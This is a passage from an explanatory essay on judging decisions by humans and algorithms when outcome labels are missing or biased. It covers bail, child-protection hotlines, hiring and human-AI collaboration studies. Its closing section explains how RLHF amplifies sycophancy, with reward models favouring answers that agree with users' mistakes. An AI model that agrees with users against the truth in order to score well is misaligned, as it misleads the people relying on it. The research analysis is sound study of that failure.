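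| Who chooses the extra people to detain | Fall in failures to appear if detention rises by 6.6 points | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 8% | about 8.2 points |
| Judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model that predicts judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model that predicts failure to appear | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The judges did only slightly better than chance on these additional cases. The model did better than every group of judges, though the gap was smaller for stricter groups.

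The lenient judges might have had private information that explains this. If it made them especially good at spotting hidden risks, the people they released would miss court less often than people with the same records whom other judges released. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained only on the lenient judges' cases accurately predicted outcomes in the stricter judges' cases. They also found that when the same judge was more lenient at some times or courthouses than at others, outcomes for people with the same predicted risk did not differ.

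Contraction can only add detentions. To estimate what would happen if the model also released people whom judges had detained, the researchers inferred the missing outcomes from those of released people with similar records. At the judges' overall release rate, failures to appear would have fallen by an estimated 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have detained about 42% fewer people with the same number of failures to appear.

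These larger figures may be too high, because detained people may be riskier than their records suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo, which judges can see but the model cannot. They therefore calculate a worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. If those judges release 90% of people with a certain record, and 10% of those released fail to appear, the rate for the whole group is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 19%. Under this assumption, the model still reduces failures to appear by about 14% (58% of the original reduction), or detention by about 19% (44% of the original reduction). Much of the gain remains because it comes mainly from detaining very risky people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

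A national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties gave similar but smaller results. At the same release rate, the model reduced failures to appear and re-arrests by a combined 18.8%. That dataset does not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the contraction test. All the simulations also assume that courts do exactly what the model recommends.

### Are the judges responding to noise?

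The third row of the table above comes from a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict whether judges would release a defendant, using no data on failures to appear. They then detained people in order of how likely judges were to detain them, according to the model. This achieved about half the gain of the model trained on outcomes. Goldberg found the same effect in clinicians, whose own judgments were less accurate than formulas that imitated them.

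A model of many judges may do better than the judges themselves because it averages out their individual quirks. To test this, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these also did better than the real judges. They conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, is noise and not useful private information.

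That conclusion is a little too strong. The test shows that departures from the pattern did more harm than good overall, but they could still contain some useful information mixed with more noise. The emergency doctors studied by Alur and colleagues were less accurate than a simple score, yet they clearly knew things the score left out. Judges could likewise be worse than a model and still be worth consulting.

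### Checking for omitted aims

The judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error that results when a comparison ignores such aims. They chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task, and they warn against extending their conclusions to sentencing. A sentencing judge also considers retribution, deterrence and remorse, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that a model can sentence better.

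Even in bail cases, judges might ignore the law and consider public safety, so the researchers also checked other outcomes. Releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, but choosing them by their predicted risk of failing to appear, also reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Using a model trained to predict those three crimes reduced them by 57.3% and still led to fewer failures to appear than the judges' decisions. So a judge who cared about any mixture of these outcomes would have done better with the model's ranking.

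Racial equality is another possible aim. The model did not use race, and Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the people it detained, compared with 88.9% of those the judges detained. When the researchers prevented the model from detaining more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. It also kept an advantage when they limited how many people it could detain in each three-month period, to account for full jails.

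The data did not include employment or family circumstances. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on judges' aims relating to these in a 1981 Philadelphia experiment, which gave eight of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges moved towards the recommendations, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already achieving their aims. This evidence is weak, because judges might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

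An unrecorded aim can also look like noise. Suppose a judge releases some risky defendants because they care for small children. If the data don't include this fact, a model that imitates the judge will detain these defendants and prevent more missed court dates. By the study's measure, the judge's decisions to release them would then count as random errors.

Bail amounts also complicate the comparison. Judges often set a sum that a defendant must pay to go free, and they might judge the risk correctly but misjudge what the defendant can afford. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, notes that the researchers simplified the problem by not assessing whether to set bail or how much. However, when the researchers checked the defendants whom judges released without requiring any money, 59.2% of the riskiest 1% had failed to appear, so misjudging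 what defendants can afford cannot fully explain why judges release high-risk defendants.

Comparing recorded outcomes cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Every measure of re-arrest, for example, has the bias that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe. Failure to appear depends less on where police patrol, because the court records it, but it does not distinguish someone who fled from someone who couldn't get the morning off work. The problem would be much worse at a child-abuse hotline, where the label is whether the child was removed from home.

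### A test that allows for unknown aims

Rambachan, who proved the bias-reversal result with Roth, has developed a test of whether any way of weighing missed court dates against the harm of detention could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's beliefs about risk were correct. One can therefore run the test without knowing how the judge actually weighs the two.

A judge with correct beliefs would release people below some cutoff and detain people above it. The cutoff can be anywhere, and it can differ between, say, younger and older defendants. But among people for whom the cutoff is the same, no released group can be riskier on average than a detained group:

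max over x of P(Y=1 | X=x, D=1) ≤ min over x of P(Y=1 | X=x, D=0)

Here D = 1 means release, and x covers the different records of people who share a cutoff. The right side is unknown because detained people have no outcomes, but random assignment lets one calculate an upper limit from other judges' cases.

Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 young defendants with short records and releases 60, of whom three fail to appear. A more lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, of whom five fail to appear. Even if the other ten would all have failed to appear, the total would be 15 in 100, so at most 12 of the 40 defendants the first judge detained, or 30%, would have failed to appear. Now suppose the first judge also releases young defendants with long records, and 45% of them fail to appear. No single risk cutoff can justify releasing a group with a 45% risk while detaining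 one with a risk of at most 30%, so the first judge has misjudged the risk of at least one group.

The test lets judges use any private information that predicts the outcome when they choose whom to release within each group, and it lets each judge have different aims. It requires at least one recorded feature, here the length of the record, that matters to the judge only as evidence of risk. If judges could have a separate cutoff for every kind of record, almost any decision would be consistent with some set of aims. The test also assumes that the label measures what the judge is trying to prevent, so a judge who worried about violence but not about missed court dates could fail it without making a mistake.

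Rambachan applied the test to pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted set of aims could explain. A judge who fails the test is not necessarily worse than a model, which can also make systematic mistakes.

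### Randomising whether the judge sees the score

In the studies above, the judges never used the model they were compared with. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without them in the rest.

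The design reveals whether the recommendation helps, even though nobody learns what people given cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, so they contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one half, the judge must be requiring unnecessary bail from fewer of them. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases:

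| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 615 | +15 |
| Cash bail, though the person would have committed no crime | Unknown | Unknown | −15 |

The score would prevent 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes is unknown in both halves. If ℓ is the cost of unnecessary bail relative to a release followed by a new crime, the change in the average cost of mistakes is

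change in P(D=1, Y=1) − ℓ × change in P(D=1, Y=0)

where D = 1 again means release. D’Amour shows that the same result follows from the two figures used in contraction, the release rate and the share of all cases that end in a failure. The formula makes the trade-off between them explicit, which matters when different people bear the costs. In lending, for example, the lender loses money on a default, and a reliable applicant loses out from a refusal.

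The experiment had no group in which the formula decided alone, so it can only set limits on how the formula compares with the judge. The percentages come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| Who favours release? | Score hidden | Score shown | Which decision was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54.1% | 57.3% | Same decision, so no difference |
| Judge only | 20.7% | 17.1% | Known from the outcome |
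| Formula only | 9.4% | 7.4% | Unknown |
| Neither | 15.8% | 18.2% | Same decision, so no difference |

All the uncertainty comes from cases in which only the formula favours release. In each of these, either the judge or the formula is right, but not both. Such cases make up 9.4% of the total, so if both kinds of error are weighted equally, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range of about 19 percentage points.

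Using both halves of the experiment can narrow the range. Suppose the formula would release 700 people in every 1,000. In one half, the judge releases 600 of those 700, of whom 80 commit a new crime and 520 do not. In the other half, the judge releases 610 of the 700, of whom 100 commit a new crime and 510 do not. Because the halves are alike, at least 100 of the 700 would commit a new crime if released, and at least 520 would not. The outcomes of only 80 people remain uncertain, compared with 100 or 90 when using one half alone.

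Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, with a new crime as the outcome. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the overall rate of mistakes or on either kind of mistake. The formula alone required unnecessary bail from substantially more people than the judge did, and there was generally no significant difference in how often each released someone who committed a new crime. The judge was clearly better than the formula if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, down to 0.01, neither was clearly better.

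The researchers also looked for cases where showing the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the risks of non-appearance and new crime were both fairly high and the score also predicted violence. This would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point. They used the same data to evaluate Llama3, an open-source language model that played no part in the experiment. It required unnecessary bail far more often than the judge did, though newer models might do better.

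This result is compatible with the New York study, in which the model did much better than the judges, because the two studies addressed different questions. Kleinberg and colleagues compared rankings at the same release rate, while the Dane County formula came with its own cutoff and recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge. A stricter formula will tend to recommend more unnecessary bail than the judge, even if it ranks people equally well. The New York model was also much more complex and could use combinations of features that a simple score ignores.

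The Dane County results have limits. They use interim data from around 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so seeing it in some cases could have influenced decisions in the others and hidden some of its effect. The researchers used only first arrests to make this less likely. They also defined a correct decision by what a person would do if released without a deposit, so bail counts as correct even for someone who would have paid it and then committed a crime. Randomisation also does not correct a proxy label, because both halves of the experiment use the same one.

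### Comparing a model with all the alternatives

An organisation may need to know whether its model does better than a person and whether a fairer model would be just as accurate. Under US employment law, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, even if it serves a business need, when an alternative would serve that need with less harm to the group.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes every possible model by three numbers: its error in one group, its error in another, and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. When some outcomes are missing, no model's errors are known exactly, so the paper checks whether any possible set of values for the missing outcomes would put a given model on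 the frontier. This check requires no assumptions about how people chose the cases if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates. Missing outcomes do not affect that measure of fairness, because selection rates do not depend on outcomes.

The paper shows that if no set of missing outcomes would put the model on the frontier, one can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also shows how to construct it. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with a certain kind of record. In the past, loan officers approved 90% of these applicants, and 80% of those approved repaid. Even if every refused applicant would have defaulted, at least 72% of all such applicants would repay, so approving them all is wrong at most 28% of the time, compared with at least 72% for refusing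 them all. If the same is true in both groups, and this kind of record is equally common in each, approving these applicants makes the model more accurate for both and leaves the gap in selection rates unchanged.

If the officers had approved only 30%, the share who would repay could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, and the bank could not tell whether the change would help. The method is therefore most useful when past decision-makers gave most kinds of applicant a chance. The paper is mainly theoretical, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

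### Measuring a person's bias with few correct labels

A small set of carefully checked cases provides a better standard for judging people's decisions than the usual labels. For example, a company could ask a panel of senior recruiters to assess some applicants without time pressure. But the panel may not have assessed any of the same applicants as a particular recruiter, so it may be impossible to compare their assessments directly.

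Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, solve this by training a model to imitate the recruiter. The model reproduces the recruiter's bias, which is usually a problem but is necessary here. The researchers adjust the model so that its errors in predicting the recruiter's decisions are balanced between groups, which prevents training from adding another bias. They then test the model on the cases with correct labels. If it rejects 30% of the qualified women and 15% of the qualified men, the recruiter probably has a similar bias.

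Organisations more often compare selection rates, because this requires no correct labels. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's suggests discrimination. But a biased recruiter can equalise the rates by choosing weaker candidates from one group to meet a quota, and rates can correctly differ if a disease is more common in one group. Dong and colleagues instead measure differences in mistakes. Their method did at least as well as the alternatives in tests across several kinds of data and bias.

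The method depends on the panel being right. Dong and colleagues advise against replacing the panel with a majority vote of the people being evaluated, because they may share the same stereotypes. The imitation also uses only the recorded features. If a recruiter marks down candidates for an accent that isn't recorded in the file, the imitation can't reproduce that part of the bias, and the measured gap will be too small.

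## Do people in practice correct for a model's errors?

Organisations that show a model's score to a judge, recruiter or call worker usually let that person override it, and count on them to notice when it is wrong. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately showing wrong scores to people who decide whether a child needs help, but the Allegheny hotline accidentally showed its call workers wrong scores.

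### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

After introducing its tool in August 2016, the county discovered a fault in how the system collected the tool's inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown. They studied 11,802 referrals in which workers had a choice, leaving out calls that the law requires the county to investigate.

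At that time, a report with a removal score of 18 or more got a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The tool changed which families workers screened in. After it was introduced, they screened in 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the share of all reports screened in stayed at about 45%. But workers did not always follow the flags, screening in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

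The difference between 66% and 57% is weak evidence that workers spotted the mistakes. The longer 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* counts only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points. That version also found hints that the flag itself influenced workers. They seemed more likely to screen in a report with a mistaken flag than a similar report without one, and the families they investigated as a result seemed less likely to receive services. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

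Scores that were too low provide stronger evidence. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Among the reports investigated, more than half of those with a higher correct score led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Because of the fault, only 891 of the 2,849 reports in the 2022 sample that should have shown a flag did so, yet workers screened in the reports with a missing flag about as often as those with a visible one.

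The workers may not have realised that these scores were wrong. The errors were not random, because a query that wrongly returns zero affects only families with something on record, and calls about those families may also have been more alarming. Workers who listened to the call and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern. The figures do show that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly.

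People do not always correct for errors of this kind. The 2022 version cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

The error at the hotline was in the features, X, not the label, Y. Workers could look up a family's true history in the county's records, and the researchers could compare the workers' decisions with the model's score recalculated from correct inputs. Neither is possible with label bias, because no database holds the right answer and the recalculated score would still be biased. If a worker screens in a child in real danger despite a correctly calculated low score, the worker has corrected for the label, but the study's measure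 would treat this as disagreement with an accurate score. The study therefore shows that people can avoid being misled by wrong inputs, but it doesn't show whether they can correct for a wrong label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They could still hear the call and look up the records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a number. A list of the inputs behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have convinced workers that they didn't need to check the records themselves. Nobody knows whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

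### Racial gaps in screening

The 2022 version also compares the workers' choices with what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of reports but picked only those with the highest displayed scores.

| Reports screened in | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| About other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
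| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine points with or without the tool, but it would have been 15 points if workers had followed the scores alone. In 2022, Cheng and others reported a similar result from four years of decisions at the hotline. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 points between Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to nine. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits.

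The smaller gap does not prove that the workers corrected a bias, because giving a score less weight shrinks the gap it creates, whether or not there is a good reason to do so. If workers had chosen families by tossing a coin, the gap would have been zero. The county's records do not measure danger, so they cannot show which gap is closest to the truth. The workers' decisions were also not statistically neutral about race. Both before and after the tool was introduced, the odds that they would screen in a report about a Black child were about 1.5 times the odds for another report with the same score and similar allegations.

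### Two randomised trials in child protection

A trial in a large Colorado county comes closer to testing people against the construct. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a random draw for each household determined whether the team could see a tool's score. The trial covered 4,681 children. As in Allegheny, the score reflected the chance of removal within two years, and it summarised the family's past records but not the new allegation. But *Better Together?* judges the results by statewide hospital records, which the agency neither produces nor directly influences.

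Children did better when the team could see the score. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, and access to the score reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. All six kinds of visit became less common. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although chance would produce a change of that size about 7% of the time. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. That result is much clearer statistically, but the researchers had not planned the comparison.

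In 11% of the cases assigned to have a score, a temporary problem stopped the team from seeing it when they tried, and those children did no better than the children without scores. Families were also about as likely as before to go to hospital for any reason, so the fall in harm does not seem to reflect parents avoiding doctors.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and 30% of those with the top score had been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The teams instead shifted investigations towards children who were worse off by the hospital measure and away from healthier ones. Judging by their meeting notes, the score led them to talk more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. The researchers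 think the score saved workers from having to piece together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the call.

An evaluator with only the agency's own data would have missed the benefit. The trial found no significant effect on removals or on repeat reports. It was so small that it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Repeat reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who is in a position to make them. Reports from the police, which are relatively reliable, fell by 12.5%, and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance.

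The trial's findings on equality are less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. In earlier drafts, this result appeared highly significant because of an error in how a statistical command handled the data. Only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates.

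The researchers also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The tool never decided cases alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical, so this estimate depends on modelling. The workers may have corrected for the difference between removal and harm, but every score in the trial predicted the same label. Measuring how much they corrected would require a trial that compared scores trained on two different labels.

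*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no sign that it widened racial gaps. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors moved their decisions towards the score, and children seem to have benefited in both trials. Later reports are a less direct measure of harm than hospital records, because a report requires someone to notice the child and call.

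### Overrides in hiring and bail

Outside child protection, researchers have found many harmful overrides. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants, but managers could pass over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. Introducing the test increased the average time that new employees stayed. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired employees who left sooner, even though these managers chose from similar applicants. The study compared managers with each other, so it does not show how many of them chose better than the test would have.

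Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

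Both studies evaluated decisions by a recorded outcome, which was mainly how long an employee stayed for the managers and misconduct before trial for the judges. Misconduct is close to what judges are legally meant to prevent, so it is a reasonable standard for bail, although it depends on what the authorities record. Job tenure is a narrower standard. A manager who knowingly hires someone who will do excellent work but leave within a year has made a mistake by that measure. Hoffman and colleagues looked for signs that managers were giving up tenure for higher output and found none, which makes it less likely that such trade-offs explain the managers' apparent mistakes in the jobs they studied.

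An override can serve an aim missing from the model. A 2010 study by Van Donselaar and others, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that store managers changed automated stock orders in ways that accounted for the cost of handling goods in the shop. These changes would look like errors if judged only by how well orders matched the system's objective.

Overrides can also add a bias that the model lacks. Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges, who received risk scores before deciding on bail, overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The Allegheny workers showed no such racial difference in how they responded to the score.

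### How people weigh a model's advice

Field studies seldom reveal why people ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false. Participants saw a model's probability, x, that the statement was true. The model was calibrated, so someone who simply followed it would be right with probability

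max{x, 1 − x}

which is 95% if the model says 95% or 5%. When the model was confident, participants were right less often than this, so they must have given its advice too little weight.

Participants responded to the model's predictions about as strongly as they should have, but had too much confidence in their own evidence. They also made less effort when the model was confident, though this reduced their accuracy only slightly. The best arrangement used the model's predictions when it was confident and left the remaining statements to people. Showing people the model's predictions for those remaining statements barely helped.

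This advice is sound for statements whose answers have been carefully checked. With a biased label, it could take human judgment out of the cases where the label is most misleading, such as when the model confidently and correctly predicts that a child in danger will stay at home. A worker who resists the advice may look overconfident when judged against actual removals, yet still be protecting children whose danger the label doesn't record.

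Dividing the cases can also make people less accurate on the ones they receive. Deferral systems tend to pass on the rarer kind of case, because it is harder for models. Pesenti and colleagues examined a chest X-ray dataset in which 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When systems passed on about 10% of all cases, they passed on between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, varying the proportion of smooth galaxies and giving no feedback. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were.

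The participants made more mistakes on the common kind than on the rare kind, unlike airport screeners, who tend to miss weapons when few bags contain one. They seem to have expected a more even mix, and they were more likely to switch to the wrong answer after a long run of identical ones. Experts who know how common a condition is may be less prone to this. Telling people that the system passes on an unrepresentative mix might help, but the experiment did not test this.

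### When the advice or the person is biased

Removing a sensitive feature from a model may not make the decisions it supports fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) explains why, using a model of someone who holds a mistaken belief about two groups. Suppose a teacher thinks that men average 65 on a maths test and women 55, when both average 60. If an algorithm that ignores gender predicts 60 for everyone, that matches the overall average the teacher expected, so the teacher can keep believing in a ten-point gap. Separate predictions of 60 for men and 60 for women would contradict that belief.

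In a preliminary experiment, participants estimated people's maths scores from their age, gender and education, and were given the average score of similar people as advice. When that average combined men and women, participants' estimates were lower for women than for men. When the averages were separate for each gender, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, although women had done better on the test. Participants seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to ability in women, rather than rated women below men with the same profile. The separate averages helped because they came from sound scores. If the test had understated women's ability, participants would have learned that error from the averages.

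Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when a model's advice is based on skewed data. They added invented genders to real records of small loans, so that men appeared to repay on time more often than women. A model trained on these records recommended 40% of the women and 60% of the men whom participants saw. Some of the 350 participants used a model whose inputs included each applicant's gender. Others used one whose inputs included the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

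Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction made the decisions less equal. Participants who saw them accepted fewer women than participants who didn't, whether the model used gender or the university, though they noticed the unfairness only when it used gender. Telling participants about the bias had no effect on their decisions unless they also had explanations. When participants using the university model had explanations and were told about the bias, they accepted more women, and their decisions became more equal.

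Explanations raised participants' measured accuracy because the researchers measured it against outcomes in which, by design, women repaid less often. If that pattern counts as label bias, part of the gain came from people learning the bias. The size of that part is unknown because the experiment did not include a separate, correct outcome to measure against.

Seeing a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other aims. In 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing a score made participants' estimates of risk more accurate, but it also changed how they used those estimates. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced lending by 8.3%. In the bail task they responded more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial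 gap in detention by 1.9%.

Something similar may have happened in Allegheny. After the tool arrived, workers screened in more high-risk families, even when the fault had hidden the flag. The researchers suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the label it was trained on had begun to influence decisions even where its score was wrong. An evaluator who measures success by agreement with the model would count this as an improvement, even if workers had started to overlook dangers that the label omits.

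### What the experiments add up to

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They did worst on decision-making tasks, and there were signs of gains on content-creation tasks. *Better Together?* fits the pattern of gains when the person is better, because the Colorado workers had information from the call that the tool did not.

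Applying this finding requires knowing whether the person or the model is more accurate alone, and in most experiments researchers judge that by the recorded label. In the hotline example used earlier to explain deferral, the worker was the better judge of risk, but the model looked better when measured against removals. A researcher who had only the removal data would expect combining the two to work poorly and might advise the county to let the model decide.

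Few experiments could show how people handle a biased label. Of the 72 Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, only one dealt with measurement error, in ratings of toxic comments. Two gave people information the model lacked about houses, two concerned aims the model left out, and one examined selection bias in hiring. None separated justified doubt about a badly chosen label from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model after seeing it make mistakes. An organisation whose staff ignore a score therefore has little research to help it decide whether to retrain the staff or the model.

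Most trials are also poor at showing whether people improve with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 took account of changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the total effect into two parts:

total effect = effect of the first use + effect of getting used to it

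Suppose a score at first prevents four errors per 100 cases, but after a year doctors rely on it so much that they make six errors they would once have avoided. The net effect is two extra errors per 100 cases. A trial that shows the score in a random half of each doctor's cases can miss this, because the habit carries over into the cases without a score. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, some never, and others for periods that start and stop at different times. The last group would also show whether people lose skill once the tool is gone.

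### What people need to correct a biased label

A person can correct individual cases only with information about the construct that the model lacks. The hotline workers had information from the call, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. Someone who sees only the model's inputs can still make a general adjustment, such as raising the scores of a group that receives too little care, but cannot tell which members of the group need care most.

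People who know things the model doesn't may still fail to correct its errors if they misunderstand its score. Doctors in the health-cost study knew their patients, yet they corrected little of the racial bias in who joined the care programme. A doctor who believes the score measures illness has no reason to raise it for patients who are ill but cheap to treat. The Colorado county trained its workers with examples in which the score and the right decision differed. In one, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate whatever the score. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly remembered that the tool summarised a family's history and did not measure every kind of future danger. But the teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, not the probability of removal displayed beside it.

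People also need to find out whether they were right about the construct, but most feedback at work concerns the label. If a county told its workers only which children were removed from home, a conscientious worker would learn to stop giving correct warnings about children who then stay at home. Workers usually get no feedback at all on the reports they screen out.

Hospital records could fill part of this gap because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated. But such feedback would be slow and sparse. In the Colorado trial, doctors recorded maltreatment at an average of about one visit for every 80 children whose cases were decided without the score, and about 170 workers took part in the decisions. An agency would probably learn more by pooling the records and showing teams which kinds of report they had misjudged than by telling each worker what happened to a few children.

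## What happens when language models are trained on human ratings?

Chatbot developers use human judgments as labels on a very large scale. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores every answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The construct, Y*, is the quality or truth of an answer. The label, Y, is a rater's choice, which favors whatever looks good to that person at the time.

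A reward model imitates its raters, as Goldberg's formulas imitated clinicians. But the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Most reward models assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards, r:

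P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose A 60% of the time, its reward is 0.41 higher. Training then raises the average reward while keeping the language model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. If all answers of the same kind have the same reward, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 27%, and training with β = 5 raises it to 65%, so a mild preference among raters becomes the model's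 usual behaviour. A model that never agreed with the mistake before this training would not start to, because there would be no agreeing answers to favour.

Training can also make agreement more common when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than correcting ones. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 2. The agreeing answers average 0.2, and weak training (β = 1) makes them very slightly rarer. Stronger training (β = 3) multiplies the odds of agreement by about nine, because it heavily favors the few agreeing answers with a reward of 2.

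Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or questions a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

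Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues found earlier that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own requests, but they did not test this.

### Agreement, length and confidence

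In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They used only questions on which the model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

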